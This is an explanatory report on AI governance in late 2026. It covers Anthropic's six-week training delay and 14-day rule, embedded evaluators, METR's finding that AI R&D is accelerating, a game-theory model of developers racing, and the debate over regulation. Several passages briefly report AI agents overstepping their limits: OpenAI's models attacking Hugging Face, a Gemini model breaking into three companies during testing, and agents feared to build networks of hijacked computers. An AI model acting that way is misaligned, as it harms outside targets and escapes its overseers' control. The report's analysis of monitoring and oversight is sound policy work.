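- *More staff for safety.* It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
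- *Held releases.* It paused the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough for them. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring.
- *A 14-day wait.* For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

Anthropic is using the extra weeks mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and, before adopting major new algorithms, checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

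Some of this work would be worth paying for even if Anthropic cared only about profit, because a thief who copied its weights could sell access to a model that Anthropic had spent heavily to train. The delay is therefore a weaker test of whether Anthropic will sacrifice money for safety, though stolen weights would also be dangerous for everyone else.

The release hold may cost Anthropic more in the short run than the training delay, because Anthropic immediately loses sales of a finished model, while a model that starts pretraining in January wouldn't have reached customers for months anyway. But Anthropic continued to sell its existing models and had updated both Mythos and Fable in recent months, as Eadicicco notes, so customers who wanted something new could still buy it.

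### How the 14-day rule works

The wait gives staff two weeks to find faults in a model before that model helps build the next one. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

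Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October, which suggests that it completes one roughly every five or six weeks. If each of them advances the frontier, the two-week rule would keep the newest model out of capability research for about a third of the time before the next one arrives. But researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the difference between two models a few weeks apart.

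Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, which is sensible because a stronger model may be better at finding its own faults or the company's weak points. But if an engineer uses a new model on its third day to halve the number of chips that the monitoring system needs, she has done security work within the rule, and capability researchers can then use the spare chips. Improving a model's ability to follow instructions can also count as alignment research and make the model easier to sell.

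Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and hasn't said that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of which jobs used the model. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge the exemptions. The system would be easier to check if Anthropic logged every use of a new model in its first two weeks, with the reason, and let an evaluator read a random sample.

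### How much progress six weeks gives up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a full six-week loss would use up almost half of it. He puts the US lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so the same loss would use up an eighth to a quarter of it.

The actual loss should be smaller. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Developers test new methods on small models before a large run, so a model that starts training in January may benefit from experiments that would have come too late for a November start. Anthropic can also use the chips intended for pretraining to serve customers or run those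 experiments.

How much a six-week delay matters also depends on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly AI that assists human researchers.

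The estimate rests partly on benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls. The benchmarks are limited too, because they measure tasks that are easy to check. Tech Trenches, written by a programmer who uses Claude every day, says that some models released in that period were worse at his work than the ones they replaced.

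The table shows the effect a six-week delay would have at each speed if all capability work stopped. The real effect is smaller because much of that work continues.

| Anthropic's pace compared with the earlier period | Six weeks of work equals, at the earlier pace | A year with a six-week stop, compared with the earlier pace | Yearly stop needed to return to the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8 weeks | 1.15 times | 12 weeks |
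| 2 times | 12 weeks | 1.8 times | 26 weeks |
| 3 times | 18 weeks | 2.7 times | 35 weeks |

On METR's central estimate, Anthropic would give up as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about three months, which supports Amodei's claim that the delay is substantial. But even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, its models would still improve much faster over the year than they used to. The delay could shrink Anthropic's lead and still leave the world less time to prepare for each new model than it had in 2025.

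### The share price on the day of the announcement

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The company was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed at $83 a share, so the day's rise added roughly $260 billion to its value.

Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's essay, so the day's trading doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay.

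The timing fits this explanation fairly well. News of the essay was out before the US market opened, and the shares were up about 7% in the morning. They were up 11% shortly after one o'clock and rose further before the close. If investors had mainly been reacting to the essay, they would probably have done more of their buying early. The shares were also volatile. They dropped to $73.85 on 25 November and recovered to almost $92 before the essay appeared, a larger rise than on the day itself.

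The six-week delay wasn't entirely new to investors. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, almost certainly the same one, and the company went on to raise $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. This shows only that a delay of this length didn't prevent a very successful listing or cause an obvious fall in the shares. Investors might react differently to a longer delay, or to one that left Anthropic without a good product to sell.

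### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blogger still believes the company did change something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The reason for the delay is still uncertain, because large projects often run late. If Anthropic's engineers had been waiting for chips or struggling with a software problem in November, the run might have started in January anyway, and outsiders would have seen the same delay. The essay's readers need to know when Anthropic could have started, as well as when it did.

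An evaluator inside the company could find out whether Anthropic had been ready to start training and had waited. She could read planning documents written before the decision, check whether the chips and software were ready in November, and search the computing clusters' records for any large training run that began before January. She could also compare Anthropic's original conditions for starting with what it had achieved when it started. If Anthropic had been ready and had waited, she could confirm this publicly in one sentence, which would tell rivals very little about how it trains models.

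Anthropic says it has begun to give evaluators this kind of access. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). When Amodei proposed the arrangement in September, he promised evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. None of these evaluators seems to have publicly confirmed the original training date.

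METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, which was separate from this arrangement, shows how much an outsider with access can find. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

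The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can require a delay if the pace of progress doubles while the company is clearly ahead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the policy might require a future delay that would otherwise be voluntary, although Anthropic could still argue that it has no clear lead.

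But METR couldn't show the public most of its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust but can't check the reasoning.

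Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. This is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but would be a poor one for hiding whether a training run started in November or January. Keeping methods secret also helps Anthropic compete with its rivals.

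### Amodei's defense of continuing

Amodei argues that a careful company does more good by staying in the competition, because rivals copy its good practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

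Amodei admits that leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds them up. He concedes in a footnote that a company can still have some influence without leading. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore has a weaker reason to lead than its strategy suggests. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, and if it is, persuading rivals to match it would not make up for the faster race.

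Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission, and earlier in the year it did hold Mythos back from most customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that some of its choices were forced on it.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This leaves much to his judgment, since no outsider decides when the evidence is bad enough to stop. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the six-week delay, which ends whenever Anthropic is satisfied.

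When Anthropic chose the delay, it still had new versions of Fable and Mythos on the way. If its security work isn't finished in January, it will have to decide again whether to delay, as a listed company and with Google's Neon already taking customers from its rivals. Extending the delay under those conditions would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the original six-week delay, particularly if an evaluator confirmed that the model was otherwise ready to train.

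## Asking for rules that bind every developer, July to December 2026

Anthropic could postpone its own training run, but it could not make Google or OpenAI spend the same six weeks on security. In the second half of 2026, several developers asked for limits that would also apply to their rivals. By early December, they had a voluntary agreement with the White House. There were also several competing bills, but none had become federal law.

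### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI made an early attempt to prevent a race in its 2018 Charter. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting a project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise would take OpenAI out of the race when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to trigger the promise, and no rival had to do the same for OpenAI. The company also has much more to lose than in 2018, when it had no products to sell. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI might soon build its own successors, while cutting prices to win each other's customers.

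OpenAI suggested a broader arrangement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, and an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could check the largest projects. OpenAI thought companies could voluntarily start doing some of what such an agency might later require.

### The employees' letter, two pledges and the White House Accord

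On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Six weeks later Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. He used "pacing" to mean improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping development.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was concerned because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets outside their task. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.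 He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer would give outside assessors permanent access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
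- *Global coordination.* The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian countries, above all China, while continuing to restrict their access to advanced chips.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators were "a great idea" and that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but the article doesn't mention Musk making the same promise.

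The promise leaves many details unsettled. An evaluator with employee-like access might be able to read any internal message, or only see what a manager shows her. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) noted on 23 September that the companies still had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord and called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. No agency could fine a company under the Accord for dismissing its auditor. The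 three terms also don't limit how fast a company can develop models.

The Accord was still useful to Amodei because it put rivals on record as supporting outside checks. He welcomed it in November but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reported.

### Two developers decide whether to slow down

Whether a voluntary agreement can work depends on what each developer wants most. Suppose Alder and Birch are the only two frontier developers, and each must choose between slowing down and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much Alder values each outcome in two situations. Birch's values are the same with the names reversed.

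| Outcome | If Alder fears an unsafe race most | If Alder wants to win most |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 3 |
| Alder races while Birch slows down | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Alder slows down while Birch races | 0 | 0 |

In the first situation, Alder would rather slow down together than win alone. But if it slows down and Birch doesn't, it gets nothing. If Alder thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch will slow down, slowing down is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 2.5, so Alder races. At 80%, slowing down is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8, so Alder slows down.

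Suppose the chance that Birch slows down is *p*. Slowing is then worth 4*p* to Alder, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is worth more only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that want to slow down can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

In the second situation, trust doesn't help. If Birch slows down, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better by 1 either way, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed down. Alder would slow down only if racing carried a reliably enforced penalty of more than 1.

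It is hard to tell which situation real developers are in. Their leaders usually talk as if it were the first. OpenAI, for example, complains that it can't tell whether rivals follow comparable standards, which is how Alder would see its problem in the first situation. But a company in the second situation would have good reason to say the same thing while hoping its rival slowed down first.

### What verification and law each change

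Verification can solve the problem in the first situation without the threat of a fine. If an evaluator inside Birch confirms that Birch has stopped a training run, and Alder becomes 90% sure that Birch is slowing down, then slowing down is worth 3.6 to Alder and racing is worth 2.9.

The same news could make things worse if Alder mainly wants to win, because it now knows that it can race alone. Verification helps in this case only if the companies choose repeatedly and Birch would respond to cheating. Suppose the values in the table apply each month, and Birch starts racing as soon as it catches Alder. Alder gains 1 in every month that it cheats undetected, and loses 2 in every month after Birch finds out. If Birch finds out after one month, Alder's losses soon exceed its gain. If Birch takes a year, Alder has gained 12, and its losses take another six months to cancel that gain. A developer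 that expects to build self-improving AI within those 18 months may not care.

A law can add a penalty that doesn't depend on how Birch reacts. If a penalty of 1.5 were certain, racing alone would be worth 2.5 to Alder instead of 4, so it would prefer to slow down and get 3. But if the regulator catches only half of offenders, the average penalty is 0.75 and Alder still does better by racing. At that rate, the penalty would have to be above 2 to make slowing down the better choice. This is why embedded evaluators and legislation work better together than either does alone.

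### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei gave an early outline of the law he wanted, in the essay where he also announced Anthropic's training delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the outline's details.

1. *Risk assessment.* A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Most existing rules concern public releases, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing.
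2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or the outside organizations they license would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a defined procedure, so that officials couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* The access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised voluntarily would become compulsory for every frontier developer.
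4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The law would stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

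The waiting period would be much longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. If a developer finishes a stronger model every six weeks, a 60-day wait would keep its newest one or two models out of capability research at any time, and a 90-day wait would keep out the newest two or three. People would have time to study each model before it helped build another. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

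The words "significantly greater capabilities" could let developers avoid the wait. A company might finish ten models, each only slightly better than the one before, and argue that none had to wait. To prevent this, the regulator would need to compare each new model with the last one that completed the wait, rather than with the one just before it.

Amodei also wants any federal law to set only a minimum in most areas, leaving states free to go further. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he adds that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. That liability would keep some pressure on a company that passed its official tests but knew about a danger the tests had missed.

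### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, but has been less consistent about whether a government should be able to stop a model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes reactions to the company's June 2026 proposals. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, to run mandatory evaluations of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

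In September OpenAI went further, calling for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The word "gates" suggests that a model could be kept from release if it failed an evaluation. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five days later Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that "pacing is not stopping".

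Later that month OpenAI proposed international technical standards, which the existing network of government AI safety institutes would help develop. The standards would include common ways to measure progress toward self-improving AI and to report incidents. They would also define signs of weakening human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. Each government would decide whether to write the standards into law. OpenAI said the standards were not meant as a system for licensing models or requiring checks before release, InfoCom reported.

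These positions can fit together, since a company may want binding rules at home and looser standards abroad. Common measurements would be useful even without any power to block, because they would show each developer how far ahead its rivals were. But they would help mainly in the first of Alder's situations, where the companies already want to slow down.

*An Alien Mind, Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* quotes Pachocki writing in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". In November he went further and proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

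### The response of the White House and Congress

Trump rejected Amodei's first essay within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*).

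He still signed the Accord two weeks later, and his administration agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both steps are compatible with his objections, because neither requires an American company to slow down.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Representative Ted Lieu welcomed outside evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

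Other lawmakers had started with a more moderate plan. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft that would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The audits and most of the ban would then expire unless Congress renewed them.

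Under that draft, a developer could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. OpenAI took in about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If it broke one rule for six weeks to release a model early, it would owe at most $42 million. A sales gap as large as the one it had in November is worth about $1.4 billion over six weeks, so the fine would be about 3% of the possible gain, like a penalty of less than 1 in the two-developer example. The power to stop a release would be a much stronger deterrent.

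Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027, so tougher bills have a better chance of reaching a vote. But Trump can veto them, and most vetoes survive because Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override one. Some lawmakers are also discussing a special Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times.

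### Developers that did not slow down

Google signed the Accord but kept releasing models quickly. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and the end of November, ending with Neon, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Google disclosed the break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

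Google had restricted Gemini 4 Argon for 13 days, and it may have taken other precautions that outsiders can't see. The number of releases is also weak evidence of how fast a company trains its next model. But Google gained customers in November, while OpenAI was recovering from a pause and Anthropic was holding models back. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a company loses sales if it slows down while its competitors don't.

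Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He thinks each company can judge for itself when to wait. This works when a fault would harm only the company's own users, but it is much less convincing if the company fears that waiting will let a careless rival take its customers.

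Chinese developers kept releasing models too. In September the electronics company Xiaomi, which an American law wouldn't bind, released the weights of its MiMo-V2.6 models. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi said the strongest scored 46.3 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's best model scored 58 that month.

Amodei proposes slowing China down by other means. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which he says would strengthen export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also block Chinese companies' remote access to data centers and do more to stop them from training on American models' answers. These measures could give American developers more time, but may also make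 China less willing to cooperate on safety, the third step of his September plan.

The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September while calling for restraint, and that both said they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law makes it risky for the developers to sign a contract that requires each of them to hold back its next model. The law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and companies that agree to delay their products or limit their quality are behaving much like a cartel. Customers would get better models later and might pay more for the existing ones.

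Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and the association could not decide that competition itself was harmful.

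Common safety tests are easier to defend. If Alder and Birch test for biological misuse in the same way, they can still compete on price, quality and launch dates. An agreement to wait 60 days before using any new model for research is closer to a limit on output. Pachocki's thresholds fall in between, since they would stop development only until a company met a safety condition. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, calling some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" in a passage quoted by The Indian Express.

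Legislation avoids most of this difficulty. Rivals are allowed to lobby together for a law that restricts them, and they don't need a private agreement to obey it. Congress could also allow specific safety agreements, ideally with an official present to make sure the companies don't discuss prices. Informal encouragement from the White House doesn't give the same protection, so executives who used the Accord to agree on launch dates would be taking a legal risk.

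Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did. A developer that never wanted to slow down can also use the law as an excuse.

### Whether the rules would protect today's leaders

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would benefit Anthropic and other established companies, because start-ups can't afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint in response to Amodei's November essay. He added that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but never discussed controlling the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports.

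Anthropic has tried to exempt small companies. Under the policy framework it published in June, the rules would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up that builds a legal assistant on top of Claude would have no obligations under these rules. But the spending test could cover a company with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars.

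Pacing could also help challengers catch up if a law stops the leading developer at a capability threshold while it improves its safeguards. A waiting period most hurts the developer that relies most on its own newest model for research, which may well be Anthropic. The objection that rules favor leading developers is stronger for audits and paperwork, which cost a small company a larger share of its income, and for open models, whose makers can't monitor or recall what they have released.

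The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets part of its funding from a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. METR has nevertheless published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Accenture's contract is more worrying, because a company that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to please it. Developers could instead pay a fee to the government, which would choose the evaluators.

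Dave Karpf objects to Amodei's role more than to his goal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei partly answered this in November by proposing that the government be able to block models, including Anthropic's.

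### Whether a slowdown in one country is long enough

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports most of the five principles but thinks they would gain far too little time. His group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

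These are middle values from a wide range of possible results. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement, which is more than Amodei proposed.

Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months for American developers alone would use up 29% to 83% of the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei assumes. A much longer American slowdown would put China ahead unless China slowed down too. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China.

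Amodei could reply that a few months are still useful, and that better export controls would lengthen the lead. A domestic law could also prepare for a treaty, because the United States can't credibly promise to limit its developers until it has a way to do so. But this only works if Congress treats the law as a first step. If it stops at a 60-day wait, Lifland's estimates suggest that little will have changed.

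Lifland also doubts that regulators can tie progress to safety, as the fifth principle requires, and prefers a cap on the computing power that developers may use for AI research. Two of his colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A cap is easier to check, but it might also slow down harmless research, and developers could partly get around it by using chips more efficiently.

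### Anthropic's record of lobbying

Six weeks before Amodei published his five principles, Anthropic confirmed it was circulating a much weaker bill in Congress. Politico had obtained the draft, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its main terms.

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
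| When the government can block a model | It poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | It poses an unacceptable risk to the public |
| Which dangers count | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from the developer's control | No fixed list |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined procedure |
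| Outside checks | Periodic reviews by registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Evaluators with employee-like access, and official or licensed testers |
| State laws | Overrides some rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States can go further in most areas |

California's SB 53 uses similar figures mainly to define the risks that companies must report on, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government can step in. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the bill would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that criminals could use for fraud. The article also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

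The draft also contradicted Anthropic's position. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic could argue that its bill was such a law, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which House members had introduced that summer.

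In October, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done. By 30 November he was much harsher. He liked the essay but wrote that "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the one federal bill it had supported didn't attempt what Amodei now recommended. He thought Anthropic's whole lobbying record was consistent with wanting as little oversight as possible.

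The record is mixed. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI laws without passing any federal rules, and Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 the same year. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to weaken an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, but then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it.

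Amodei has promised that passing as much of the five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, but says he would be happy to be wrong. He suggests that someone write the federal bill Amodei described and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
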